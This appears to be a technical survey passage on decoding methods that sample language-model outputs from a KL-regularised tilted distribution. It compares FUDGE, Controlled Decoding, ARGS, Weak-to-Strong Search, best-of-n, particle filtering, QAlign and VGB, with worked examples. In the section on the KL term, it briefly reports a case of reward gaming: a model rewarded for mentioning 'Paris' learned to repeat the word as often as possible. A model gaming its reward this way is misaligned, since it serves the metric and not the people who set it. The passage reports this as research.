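As noted earlier, a decoder can sample from the tilted distribution one token at a time by weighting each token's base probability by the value of the extended prefix. To see why this works, add up the tilted probability of every output that begins with a prefix s:

p_β(s) = π_ref(s) × V(s) / Z

Here V(s) is the expected tilt, the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's ways of finishing s. Dividing the total for s plus a token a by the total for s gives the probability of a:

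p_β(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × V(s, a) / V(s)

Multiplying these probabilities along a whole output confirms the rule. Each intermediate V appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. This leaves the final V, which is exp(r(y)/β), in the numerator and the starting V, which is Z, in the denominator. The product is π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, which is exactly the tilted distribution.

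Suppose the base model gives two tokens equal probability, and that it goes on to succeed 80% of the time after one and 20% after the other. For the success-conditioned distribution, V is the chance of success, so the rule picks the tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The result depends on three conditions:

1. The score is the right value function, meaning the expected tilt under the base model's own continuations.
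2. The scores are exact. Errors can build up over a long text.
3. The decoder draws the token at random with these probabilities. Always taking the better token gives 1 and 0.

Many papers work with the soft value, Q(s) = β log V(s). Rohatgi and colleagues give its recursive form, which starts from the reward of a complete output and works backwards:

Q(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/β)

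*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) points out that sampling can estimate the soft value, because the calculation only requires an average over the base model's responses. The estimate is poor when success is rare. If a prefix leads to success once in a thousand tries, a hundred sampled continuations will all fail about 90% of the time, making the prefix appear to have no chance of success.

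Four published methods are good test cases: *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021), *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024), *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) and *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024). All four get their scores from trained networks, so none has exact values. They differ in what the score estimates and how the decoder uses it.

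| Method | What the score of a prefix estimates | How the decoder chooses |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | Chance of success under the base model | Random draw |
| Controlled Decoding, tokenwise | Average reward under the base model | Random draw |
| Controlled Decoding, blockwise | Average reward under the base model | Best of K sampled blocks |
| ARGS-greedy | A full-output reward model's opinion of the prefix | Highest score |
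| ARGS-stochastic | The same | Random draw at temperature 0.7 |
| Weak-to-Strong Search | Soft value for a smaller model | Best chunks, then the best output |

### FUDGE

Yang and Klein train a classifier to predict, from an unfinished text, whether the finished text will have some attribute, such as formality. They multiply the base model's probability for each token by the classifier's prediction and sample from the result. They derive this rule from Bayes' rule, not from the KL-regularised objective, but it is also the exact token-level solution to that objective for a binary reward. They note that scaling the classifier's logits to strengthen its effect would break the derivation, and they don't do it.

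In one test, GPT2-Medium was given the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write the second. A rule-based checker checked whether the new line was in iambic pentameter, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. One completion shows why the classifier has to predict whether the finished line will meet these requirements. The line needed to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable, and after seven syllables the decoder wrote "pretty", which put the next word, "clear", on the tenth.

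FUDGE passed the checker 44% of the time, compared with 0% for the base model and 21% for a fine-tuned model. Shakespeare's own verse passed only 45% of the time, because the checker is narrow. With exact values and the full vocabulary, FUDGE would have passed every time, provided the base model could write at least one valid line. It therefore failed the other 56% of the time because its classifiers make mistakes, it treats metre, rhyme and sentence endings as independent, and it considers only the base model's 200 most probable tokens at each step.

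### Controlled Decoding and the token-level objective

Mudgal and colleagues describe their method as provably sampling from a solution to the KL-regularised objective. Their theorem concerns an objective for one token at a time. Let m(s) be the average reward when the base model finishes the prefix s. At each prefix, the decoder's distribution π over next tokens maximises

λ × (E_{a∼π}[m(s, a)] − m(s)) − KL(π(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s)),

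where λ plays the role of 1/β. The solution is π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × exp(λ × m(s, a)), and the proof is the same rearrangement that identifies the tilted distribution as the optimum, applied to a single token. The paper itself remarks that this objective is more restrictive than the sequence-level one used to train chatbots.

The two objectives have the same KL penalty, since the divergence between two distributions over texts is the expected sum of their token-level divergences. Their reward terms differ because the average m(s, a) is taken over continuations written by the unsteered base model, although the decoder will steer every later token too. The expected tilt accounts for that later steering.

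At λ = 1, the rule gives the two tokens in the example probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.35. Most of the difference from 0.8 and 0.2 comes from the choice of λ, because λ = 1 corresponds to β = 1, where the exact rule also steers weakly.

| β | Exact sequence-level rule | Controlled Decoding, λ = 1/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.65 / 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.77 / 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.95 / 0.05 |
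| 0.1 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.998 / 0.002 |
| → 0 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 1 / 0 |

With a heavy penalty, the two rules nearly agree. As the penalty shrinks, the exact rule approaches the posterior, while Controlled Decoding approaches greedy selection of the highest-value token. Tuning λ doesn't solve the problem, because the λ needed to match the posterior depends on the success chances. A λ of about 2.3 gives 0.8 and 0.2 here, but for two tokens with success chances of 0.4 and 0.1, which the posterior would also split 0.8 to 0.2, λ would have to be about 4.6. FUDGE uses the logarithm of the success chance as the score, with λ = 1, which gives the correct split in both cases.

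A related problem arises when the reward is a log-probability, such as Mudgal and colleagues' example of the log-probability that a response is safe. Controlled Decoding then averages the log-probabilities, whereas the exact rule at β = 1 averages the probabilities. If half of a prefix's continuations are safe with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.001, the exact rule gives the prefix a weight of about 0.45 and Controlled Decoding gives it 0.03.

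Multiplying the token probabilities together shows what happens to whole outputs:

q(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / [c(s₁) × c(s₂) × … × c(s_T)],

where s_t is the prefix before token t and

c(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a | s) × exp((m(s, a) − m(s))/β)

The numerator is the tilted distribution. Each c is at least 1, and it is large when the choice of next token strongly affects the average reward. Controlled Decoding therefore lowers the probability of outputs that pass through such choices, even if their final reward is high. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026), which analyses a training method, states the general condition that token-level targets multiply to the sequence-level optimum only when these accumulated factors are the same for every output. Using soft values as the scores restores the tilted distribution.

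The effect can be large. In the earlier example, the base model picks token a 99% of the time and token b 1% of the time, and the output succeeds half the time after a and always after b. Suppose one more token after a settles whether the output succeeds. At β = 0.1, c is about 74 after a and exactly 1 after b, so Controlled Decoding picks b 60% of the time, compared with 2% under the tilted distribution. Both succeed almost every time, but Controlled Decoding has a KL divergence of 2.37 nats from the base model, compared with 0.68 for the tilted distribution.

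With graded rewards, Controlled Decoding can also lose reward. *Q♯* (2025) proves this for a small tree with two branches. For example, suppose the base model takes the left branch 5% of the time and always earns 0.5 there. It takes the right branch 95% of the time, where it earns 1 in one case out of ten and otherwise 0. The average reward is higher on the left (0.5 versus 0.1), so as β approaches 0, Controlled Decoding always goes left, earning 0.5 at a divergence of 3.00 nats. In the same limit, the tilted distribution always takes the right branch and its winning continuation, earning 1 at a divergence of 2.35 nats. Both *Q♯* and *PITA* (2025) base their guidance on the soft value instead of the average reward.

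In Mudgal and colleagues' experiments, blockwise decoding was more effective than tokenwise sampling, the version covered by the optimality theorem. Blockwise decoding samples K continuations of M tokens each from the base model, keeps the one with the highest score and repeats. Mudgal and colleagues say it is not designed to solve the sequence-level objective. When the reward was response length, however, blockwise decoding with K = 6 matched best-of-n with 50 samples in both length and divergence. When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, tokenwise sampling improved little on the baselines and blockwise decoding improved on them a lot, although neither matched best-of-n.

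Noisy scores may explain part of this. The prefix scorers agreed with human raters on about 63% of response pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model. A noisy scorer can probably compare 32-token blocks more accurately than single tokens, and larger blocks did give better results.

### ARGS and the scores of unfinished texts

In ARGS, Khanov and colleagues score each candidate token by adding the language model's score for it to w times a reward model's score for the text so far. If the reward model supplied the soft value and w were 1/β, sampling from these scores at temperature 1 would solve the KL-regularised objective exactly. Khanov and colleagues don't claim this. They present ARGS as a search framework, and they formally analyse its running time, not the distribution of its outputs.

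The greedy version takes the highest-scoring of the base model's ten most probable tokens, so it doesn't sample. The stochastic version samples at a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the distribution. Even with perfect scores, this temperature would turn the example's 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.88 and 0.12.

With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, greedy ARGS had an average reward of 6.87 and stochastic ARGS 6.56. Their diversity scores were 0.670 and 0.772, but this measure counts repeated phrases within each text, so it doesn't show whether ten responses to one prompt would differ. In another test, greedy ARGS outscored a model trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for chatbots, by 5.98 to 5.88. A similar average reward is weak evidence that a decoder reproduces what training would have done, since in the four-program example the posterior sampler and a decoder that always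 returns A have the same average reward.

ARGS also relies on a reward model that has only learned to compare complete responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model may give unfinished texts any scores, because the training loss depends only on the scores of complete responses. For example, a reward model could fit the training data perfectly while scoring every unfinished text 0. A decoder guided by it would follow the unsteered base model until the last token. The loss permits such scores, but a trained network does not necessarily produce them, and ARGS's gains suggest that its scores for unfinished texts carried some information.

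Rashid and colleagues address this by training the reward model directly on prefixes. They cut a preferred response and a rejected response to the same length, train the model to score the preferred one's prefix higher, and repeat this at many lengths. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two prefixes' scores then shows how often a response that begins with the first is preferred to one that begins with the second.

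The decoder samples tokens using these scores. The scores are now meaningful, but they still aren't expected tilts, because the continuations come from the preference dataset rather than the base model, and the scores reflect chances of winning rather than averages of exp(r/β). Rashid and colleagues acknowledge the gap and prove that each token probability is proportional to a ratio of two KL-regularised optima, one for prefixes of the current length and one for prefixes a token shorter, and that no single trained policy matches the result. They accept the gap because the exact rule requires a sum over every possible continuation. Nobody can compute that sum for long texts, but methods based on the soft value rely on estimates of it.

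A separate reward model graded summaries of Reddit posts. The remedy averaged 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, 0.32 for Controlled Decoding and 2.41 for PPO, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3. In dialogue, it led ARGS by 0.09, well within the error. Taking the highest-scoring token instead of sampling lowered the summary score to 2.06, whereas in Khanov and colleagues' test the greedy version scored higher than sampling. Both differences are small, and neither supports a general rule about which version gets more reward.

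*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a prefix by the reward of its best completion. This is the right score for finding the highest-reward output but a poor one for sampling. In the two-token example, both tokens can lead to success, so both score 1 and a sampler would pick each with probability 1/2.

### Weak-to-Strong Search

Zhou and colleagues get the soft value without training a scorer. They use a pair of small language models, one before and one after alignment training. If the trained one has reached the KL-regularised optimum, the formula for p_β(s) at the start of this section gives

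log( π_tuned(s) / π_untuned(s) ) = log V(s) − log Z

The ratio of the two models' probabilities for a prefix therefore ranks prefixes exactly as the soft value does. This gives a way to score unfinished texts, but the value applies to the small model's continuations, and Zhou and colleagues use it to guide a much larger model. In practice, training also reaches the optimum only approximately.

The decoder then searches by extending each of W partial texts with K chunks sampled from the large model and keeping the W extensions with the highest ratios. It returns the complete text with the highest ratio. The stated objective is to maximise reward while keeping the KL divergence below a limit, and the paper argues that sampling a limited number of chunks enforces this limit implicitly. A small K does keep the output close to what the large model might plausibly write, but the algorithm never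 measures the divergence or adjusts to a particular limit. The paper also warns that stronger steering can cause large divergence and over-optimisation.

Methods known as proxy or emulated fine-tuning use sampling instead of search. They multiply the large model's next-token probabilities by the ratio of the tuned small model's probabilities to the untuned one's, then sample from the result. If the large model were the same as the untuned small one, this would reproduce the tuned model exactly. These methods require all three models to share a vocabulary, whereas Weak-to-Strong Search works with different vocabularies and with models whose text output is all that's available. On the instruction-following benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, Weak-to-Strong Search raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%, using guidance from small models whose own win rates were around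 10%. This is good evidence that the search improves outputs, but it doesn't test whether they follow the tilted distribution.

### What a single output costs in nats

For binary rewards, a short identity gives the cost of returning the mode instead of sampling. Let q be any distribution that contains only successful outputs. On these outputs the base probability is s times the posterior probability, where s is the base model's success rate. Substituting this into the divergence gives

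KL(q ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y q(y) log( q(y) / (s × π*(y)) ) = KL(q ‖ π*) + log(1/s)

Any procedure that always succeeds has a KL divergence from the base model of at least log(1/s), and only the posterior achieves this minimum. In the four-program example, the divergence is 1.20 nats for the posterior sampler, 2.30 for always returning A and 3.00 for always returning D. The 1.10-nat gap between the sampler and A is log(1/0.333), the divergence of always returning A from the posterior. The reward is 1 in all three cases, so at β = 0.1 the objective J is 0.88 for the sampler, 0.77 for A and 0.70 for D. The mode has the highest J of any single output, but sampling from the posterior does better when more than one output succeeds.

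The gap in KL divergence between a deterministic decoder and a posterior sampler grows with the length of the text. If a decoder always returns the same output, its divergence from the base model is minus the log of that output's base probability. For a 200-token program whose tokens each have a base probability of 0.5, this is 139 nats. For a prompt with a 30% success rate, a posterior sampler's divergence is 1.20 nats, however long the programs are.

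### Whether the KL optimum is the goal

Whether these extra nats matter depends on the purpose of the KL term. In the discussion of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, one commenter described staying close to the original distribution as more of a hack than a goal. They saw the penalty mainly as a way to keep the model exploring during training and to slow its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. Another commenter added that a well-tuned PPO can work without an explicit penalty, because the algorithm already limits how far each update moves the model.

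*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is more favourable to the penalty but agrees that it often differs little in practice from stopping training at a chosen divergence. It cites a finding that, at the same divergence, explicit penalties raise the reward model's score but not the true reward.

Korbak and colleagues reply that the method succeeds because of the divergence, not the reward maximisation. Maximising reward alone makes models degenerate. In one case, a model given a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" learned to repeat the word as often as possible, although one mention earned the full reward. Methods that fit a target distribution without maximising a reward work well. This is a good argument for having a target distribution, but it doesn't establish that the tilted base model is the best target.

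Recent training experiments suggest that the effect of a KL penalty depends on the base model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) concludes that the penalty preserves diversity but somewhat reduces training accuracy when the base model is capable, and can hold back learning when it is weak. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared a KL penalty with a method that replays correct solutions found earlier in training. On the PantryPlan task, a small Qwen model kept far more diversity with a penalty weight of 0.3 than with replay (0.931 against 0.557 on the paper's measure) and solved slightly more problems within eight attempts. On a mathematical task, the same penalty cut the share of problems solved within eight attempts to 21%, compared with 82% for replay.

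Another reply in the online discussion argues that the role of the KL term depends on the model's purpose. The term has a principled meaning if the model is meant to be a good predictor of text, because it lets the feedback select a conditional distribution that the predictor already contains. For an agent that acts in the world, the best action is usually not random, and staying close to the original distribution is useful only as a means to an end. One participant called this a philosophical difference and suggested that a conversational source of knowledge is closer to a text predictor.

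The two sides disagree more about training than about decoding. Exploration and slow updates are reasons to penalise divergence during training, but they don't apply to a decoder with a fixed model and a fixed reward. The reasons to target the KL optimum in decoding are diversity, calibration and errors in the reward.

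## How posterior sampling is done and what it costs

A sampler with exact values can draw from the posterior in a single pass through the text. Without them, it can draw whole outputs until one succeeds, or use approximate values and correct their errors with extra computation.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws outputs from the base model until the checker returns 1. It gives exact draws from the posterior and needs only the base model and the reward. The number of attempts follows a geometric distribution, so the average is one over the acceptance rate, as *Efficient Rejection Sampling in the Entropy-Optimal Range* (2025) explains. Here the acceptance rate is the base model's success rate, s, so the average is 1/s. At a success rate of 0.1%, the average is 1,000 attempts, and one run in twenty takes more than about 3,000.

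A sampler limited to K attempts returns nothing with probability (1 − s)^K, where s is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) shows in a lemma that any output the sampler does return is still an exact draw from the target distribution.

For graded rewards, the sampler works like the partly random checker described earlier. It accepts an output y with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. With the reviewer's scores, it needs 7.0 draws on average at β = 0.1 and 19.3 at β = 0.02. As β approaches 0, it accepts almost nothing except D, the best program, so the average approaches 20, which is one over D's base probability.

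This version requires knowing r_max. If the sampler assumes too low a maximum, the best outputs would need an acceptance probability above 1, so the sampler returns them less often than it should. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes this as clipping the target. In the reviewer's example, a sampler that assumed a maximum of 0.9 would accept all four working programs every time and return D with probability 0.167 instead of 0.352.

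*Uniform Race* (2026) avoids a preset threshold by giving N candidates random scores and returning the one with the highest score. The scores are chosen so that, if the winning score is t, the output follows the target restricted to outputs whose importance weight (target probability divided by base probability) is below t. Dividing the importance weight by a random number between 0 and 1 gives one such score. The winning score tends to rise with more candidates, so the restriction excludes less of the target.

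### Best-of-n as a sampler

Best-of-n draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest reward. If the reward is binary and ties are broken at random, it is equivalent to rejection sampling with a limit of n attempts. Choosing at random among the successes has the same effect as taking the first one, because the draws are independent and come from the same distribution. The general formula in *BOND* (2024) then reduces, for any successful output y, to

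P(y) = π_ref(y) × [1 + (1 − s) + … + (1 − s)^(n−1)] = π*(y) × [1 − (1 − s)^n]

The factor in brackets is the same for every success, so the successes follow the posterior exactly at any n. In the four-program example, best-of-8 fails 5.8% of the time and otherwise returns A, B, C and D in the posterior's proportions. If the base model succeeds once in a thousand tries, best-of-n needs an n of about 4,600 to fail at most 1% of the time.

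If best-of-8 broke ties by returning the most likely of its successful programs, it would return A 57% of the time instead of 31%, and a larger n would turn it into a search for the posterior's mode.

With graded rewards, best-of-n has no fixed target distribution. Its choice depends only on the order of the scores, so raising D's score from 1.0 to 100 would not affect it, although the same change would move almost all of the tilted distribution's probability to D. The table shows how best-of-n behaves under the reviewer's scores.

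| Method | A | D | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1 (base model) | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.700 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.242 | 0.337 | 0.058 |
| Best-of-20 | 0.143 | 0.642 | 0.001 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.000 |
| Tilted, β = 0.1 | 0.259 | 0.352 | 0.000 |

Best-of-8 is close to the tilted distribution at β = 0.1, but more samples take it further away. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, make this comparison precise under strong assumptions. If the rewards of the base model's outputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then best-of-n resembles a tilted distribution with an effective β of

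β*(n) = σ / [√(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π) / (2√(2 log n))]

The penalty on divergence falls slowly as n increases, from about 0.73σ for 10 samples to 0.42σ for 100 and 0.32σ for 1,000. With an imperfect reward model, extra computation therefore selects more strongly for the model's errors. A sampler with a fixed β would instead use extra computation to approximate the same distribution more closely.

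Best-of-n sampling resembles posterior sampling more closely in average reward than in spread. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, exponential tilting shifts the mean and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, but the best of 100 draws has a standard deviation of only about 0.43σ.

Many papers use log n − (n − 1)/n as the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, the base model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when every output has a different reward and n is small enough that the same output is unlikely to be sampled twice.

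Binary rewards break the first condition, so the formula can be far off even for long texts that never repeat. As n grows, the true divergence approaches log(1/s), which is the posterior's divergence from the base model. In the four-program example, the true divergence at n = 8 is 0.93 nats, and the formula gives a bound of 1.20. At n = 100 the bound is 3.6 nats, but the true divergence never exceeds 1.20 for any n. A graph of reward against divergence that uses the formula can therefore make best-of-n look much further from the base model than it is.

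*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that many papers call best-of-n "rejection sampling", although the two have different output distributions when rewards are graded.

### Errors in token-by-token sampling

Rejection sampling of whole outputs becomes impractical when success requires many steps to all go right. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the base model writes strings of the letters a, b and c at random, and a string succeeds if it contains no c. For strings of 100 letters, rejection sampling generates about 4 × 10¹⁷ strings on average before one succeeds. A sampler with exact values can reject each c as it appears, so it generates an average of 1.5 letters for each one it keeps, or 150 letters in all.

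In general, the compute needed for whole-output rejection depends on the largest factor by which conditioning on success raises the probability of a complete output. The compute needed for token-level sampling depends on the largest such factor for a single token, multiplied by the length H. The factor for a complete output can reach 2^H even when the factor for every single token is at most 2.

Learned values are not exact, however, and small errors can build up. Suppose the value function in the letter example is correct except that it overrates every string ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. The posterior gives *a* and *b* equal probability at each position, but the sampler picks *a* with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), or 0.524 if ε = 0.1. Over H letters, this adds about εH/4 *a*'s on average. The number of *a*'s has a standard deviation of about √H/2, so the shift measured in standard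 deviations grows as ε√H.

Total variation distance measures how far the sampler's distribution is from the posterior. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. With ε = 0.1, the distance is about 0.19 for strings of 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. Every string still passes the checker, so the success rate would not reveal this error.

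A learned value function can also lag behind the text it scores. In a second example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes random zeros and ones, and the reward favours ones, so the tilted distribution gives 1 a probability of 0.73 at each position. The learned value of a prefix is the true value of that prefix without its last token. This estimate is always within a factor of two of the true value, but it gives every possible next token the same score, so the sampler just reproduces the base model.

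These failures depend on the scores being inconsistent with one another. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if the learned scores are the exact value function for a slightly different reward, the sampler draws exactly from the distribution for that reward, so its error doesn't grow with length beyond the error in the scores. The ratio of two language models' probabilities, which Weak-to-Strong Search uses, is consistent in this sense for the untuned model's own continuations. A network that learns to predict the value of each prefix separately isn't guaranteed to be consistent.

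### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo, or particle filtering, corrects errors by growing a population of K partial outputs, called particles, and comparing them as they grow. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, guide the population with a learned estimate ψ of the value function, which they call a twist. In the simplest version, each step works as follows:

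1. Extend every particle by one token drawn from the base model.
2. Give each particle the weight ψ(new prefix) / ψ(old prefix). For a finished output, the actual reward or tilt replaces ψ in the numerator.
3. Draw K particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Particles with high weights tend to multiply, and those with low weights tend to disappear.

After the last token, the sampler draws one complete output in proportion to the final weights. Multiplying the weights along a complete output cancels every intermediate ψ and leaves the reward divided by a constant. The target is therefore the posterior for a binary reward, or the tilted distribution for a graded one, even if the twists are wrong, as long as they don't give zero to a prefix that could succeed. The best twist is the true value function, because it gives the partial outputs the right distribution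 at every length.

In the four-program example, with 100 particles and exact values, about 40 particles start with "sort" and 60 with "loop". Their weights are 0.375/0.30 = 1.25 and 0.25/0.30 = 0.83, so resampling corrects the split to about 50 of each, which matches the posterior. At the next step, about 19 of the "sort" particles and 12 or 13 of the "loop" particles become working programs. Their weights are 1/0.375 and 1/0.25, so the two groups again have equal total weight.

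If the twist instead swaps the two values, giving 0.25 to "sort" and 0.375 to "loop", resampling leaves about 31 particles with "sort" and 69 with "loop". The final weights are then 4 for working programs that start with "sort" and 2.67 for those that start with "loop", so the two groups still have equal total weight. The number of working programs falls only from 31 to 29. But over a long text, a bad twist can eliminate every particle that would have succeeded before the final reward can correct the error.

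The correction becomes exact only as the number of particles approaches infinity. With a single particle there is nothing to select from, so this version returns an ordinary draw from the base model. With more particles, the product of the average weights at each step is an unbiased estimate of the normalising constant, up to the known starting twist. For a binary reward, this constant is the base model's success rate. The estimated distribution over outputs is still biased for any finite number of particles, because computing it requires dividing by the estimated constant. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes this bias for importance sampling, which is the same method without intermediate resampling.

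Zhao and colleagues use particles more efficiently by drawing the next token in proportion to π_ref × ψ instead of from the base model. The weight is then the average of ψ over the possible next tokens, divided by ψ for the current prefix. This ratio is always 1 if the values are exact. With one particle, the method becomes the token-level sampler from the letter example. Using several particles allows the weights to correct for the inconsistencies that accumulate in that sampler.

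Posterior sampling takes about as much computation as K complete generations, plus K evaluations of the twist per token, or more if the sampler scores every candidate token. The twist can be computed without training a network. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) suggests hand-written scores, such as a bonus for partial sentences that contain words typical of the required grammatical construction. Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, estimate future rewards by generating several continuations during decoding. This avoids training but adds computation to every step where they use it.

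### What a particle filter with repeated scores samples from

In *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) apply particle filtering to mathematical reasoning. Each particle is a partial solution that grows one reasoning step at a time and is scored by a process reward model. They describe the target as the base model's distribution conditioned on every step being accepted, which multiplies a solution's base probability by the acceptance probabilities of all its steps.

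This is a valid posterior, but it conditions on a different event. If each score is the chance that a step is correct given the steps before it, the product is the chance that the whole chain of reasoning is correct. If each score is instead the chance that the whole partial solution will lead to a correct answer, multiplying the scores counts the same evidence repeatedly.

The algorithm they print is different again. At every step it scores the entire partial solution and resamples with probabilities proportional to the exponential of that score. It never divides by the previous score, so the intermediate scores don't cancel. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues give the target for any filter of this general kind, which is the base probability multiplied by all the weights along the way. With many particles and solutions of equal length, the filter therefore samples from

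q(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T),

where v_t is the score after step t. This is not the success-conditioned distribution, even if every score is the exact chance of success. The table shows both versions for the four-program example, with exact values at the opening and for the complete program.

| Target | A | B | C | D | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.233 | 0.167 | 0 |
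| Product of prefix values | 0.400 | 0.213 | 0.187 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Exponential of summed values | 0.192 | 0.136 | 0.119 | 0.096 | 0.457 |

The product gives "sort" too much weight because it counts both that opening's higher value and the success of the finished program. The exponential version leaves many failing programs because a score of 1 gets only 2.7 times the weight of a score of 0. The last row also assumes a final resampling of the complete programs. The printed algorithm skips this step and stops after the last extension, so about 70% of its programs would fail.

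The distortion grows with the number of steps. If two correct solutions have equal base probability, and one scores 0.9 at each of ten intermediate steps while the other scores 0.5, the posterior gives them equal probability. The product makes the first 357 times as likely, and the exponential version 55 times. Favouring the first could be useful if low scores indicate bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, but it also penalises a sound approach whose merit only becomes clear late. Exponentiating the change in log value between consecutive steps would give Zhao and colleagues' weights and restore the posterior.

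Puri and colleagues' main argument for sampling doesn't depend on this. They argue that search relies too heavily on the highest scores, whereas random resampling keeps alternatives available when the reward model is wrong. With scores between 0 and 1, no particle can have more than about 2.7 times another's weight at a single step, so one overrated prefix is unlikely to displace all the others immediately. Their benchmark results, covered in a later section, test this resampling procedure rather than exact posterior sampling.

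With N particles, the filter generates about as much text as N complete solutions. Puri and colleagues also describe particle Gibbs, which runs the filter repeatedly and carries one complete solution from each run into the next as a reference. Resampling never replaces the reference, but other particles can branch off from it.

### Regenerating part of an output

Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, starts from a complete output and revises it repeatedly. It uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which turns a simple way of proposing changes into a sampler for a chosen distribution. Each step works as follows:

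1. Choose a random position in the current output.
2. Keep the text before that position and let the base model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new output with the probability below; otherwise keep the old one.

min{ 1, exp((r(new) − r(old))/β) × length(old)/length(new) }

The full acceptance rule also includes the base probabilities of the two outputs and the probabilities of proposing each from the other. These cancel, apart from the length ratio, because the base model generates the new ending. The length ratio remains because any given cut position is less likely to be chosen in a longer text. QAlign therefore doesn't need the model's probabilities and can work with a commercial model that only returns text, provided that the model can continue a given prefix.

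Under the reviewer's scores at β = 0.1, the sampler always accepts a move from A to a D of equal length and accepts the reverse move 37% of the time. It can therefore leave the best output, while a search that accepted only improvements would stay there. Each rejected proposal counts as a repeat of the current output, and the resulting sequence of outputs converges to the tilted distribution.

The main source of error is stopping too early. The sampler rarely rewrites the beginning of a long text, so successive outputs usually share their openings. Suppose the programs in the four-program example are each 100 tokens long, the first token is "sort" or "loop", and the sampler accepts only working programs. To switch from "sort" to "loop", the sampler has to cut at the first token, which has a 1 in 100 chance at each step, and then write a working "loop" program, which has a 15% chance. The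 switch takes about 670 steps on average, whereas rejection sampling produces an independent working program every 3.3 draws.

QAlign is more useful when complete successes are rare but a good opening makes further successes much easier to find. Each step generates about half a response on average and calls the reward model once. Steps within a chain must run in order, but several chains can run in parallel. Faria and Smith return the most common answer in the chain or, for open-ended text, the output most similar to the others, so their final output is usually not a random draw.

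### A random walk that can delete tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues' sampler, VGB, corrects a value function's errors by sometimes deleting the last token. From a prefix s, it chooses between two kinds of move:

- adding a token a, with weight π_ref(a | s) × V̂(s, a)
- deleting the last token, with weight V̂(s)

Here V̂ is the learned value function. The walk also stays where it is half the time, which the proof requires.

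In the long run, the walk crosses the link between a prefix and its extension equally often in each direction, at a rate proportional to the extension's base probability times its learned value. A complete output has only one link, back to the text without its last token. If the walk uses the actual reward for complete outputs, it therefore visits them in proportion to π_ref(y) × r(y), which is exactly the posterior. Errors in the intermediate values change how long the walk spends on unfinished texts but not the relative frequencies of the finished ones.

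Deleting tokens also lets the walk use information that becomes available only after a token is added. In the example where the value function doesn't depend on the last token, the values don't distinguish a 0 from a 1 when the walk adds one, but they do one step later. Ignoring pauses, the walk then deletes the token with probability 65% if it was a 0 and 41% if it was a 1.

Even with exact values, the walk adds and deletes tokens equally often, because the weights for adding a token sum to V(s), which is also the weight for deleting one. Such a walk takes about H² moves to cover a distance of H and spends only 1/(2H) of its time at complete outputs.

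The main theorem assumes that V̂ is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value for every prefix and that the final reward is exact. Up to logarithmic factors, VGB then needs about H² × (1 + ε)⁴ × log(1/δ) moves for the distribution of its complete outputs to be within total variation distance δ of the posterior. Each run ends on a complete output with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so repeating runs until one does takes about H³ moves in total. Making the walk pause longer at complete outputs reduces this total to about H².

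For a text of 1,000 tokens, H² is a million, while ordinary generation takes 1,000 steps. Treating the text as 50 blocks of 20 tokens reduces H² to 2,500, but each move then involves generating blocks and testing them by rejection. In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop the walk the first time it reaches a complete output, which takes much less computation but means the theorem no longer applies.

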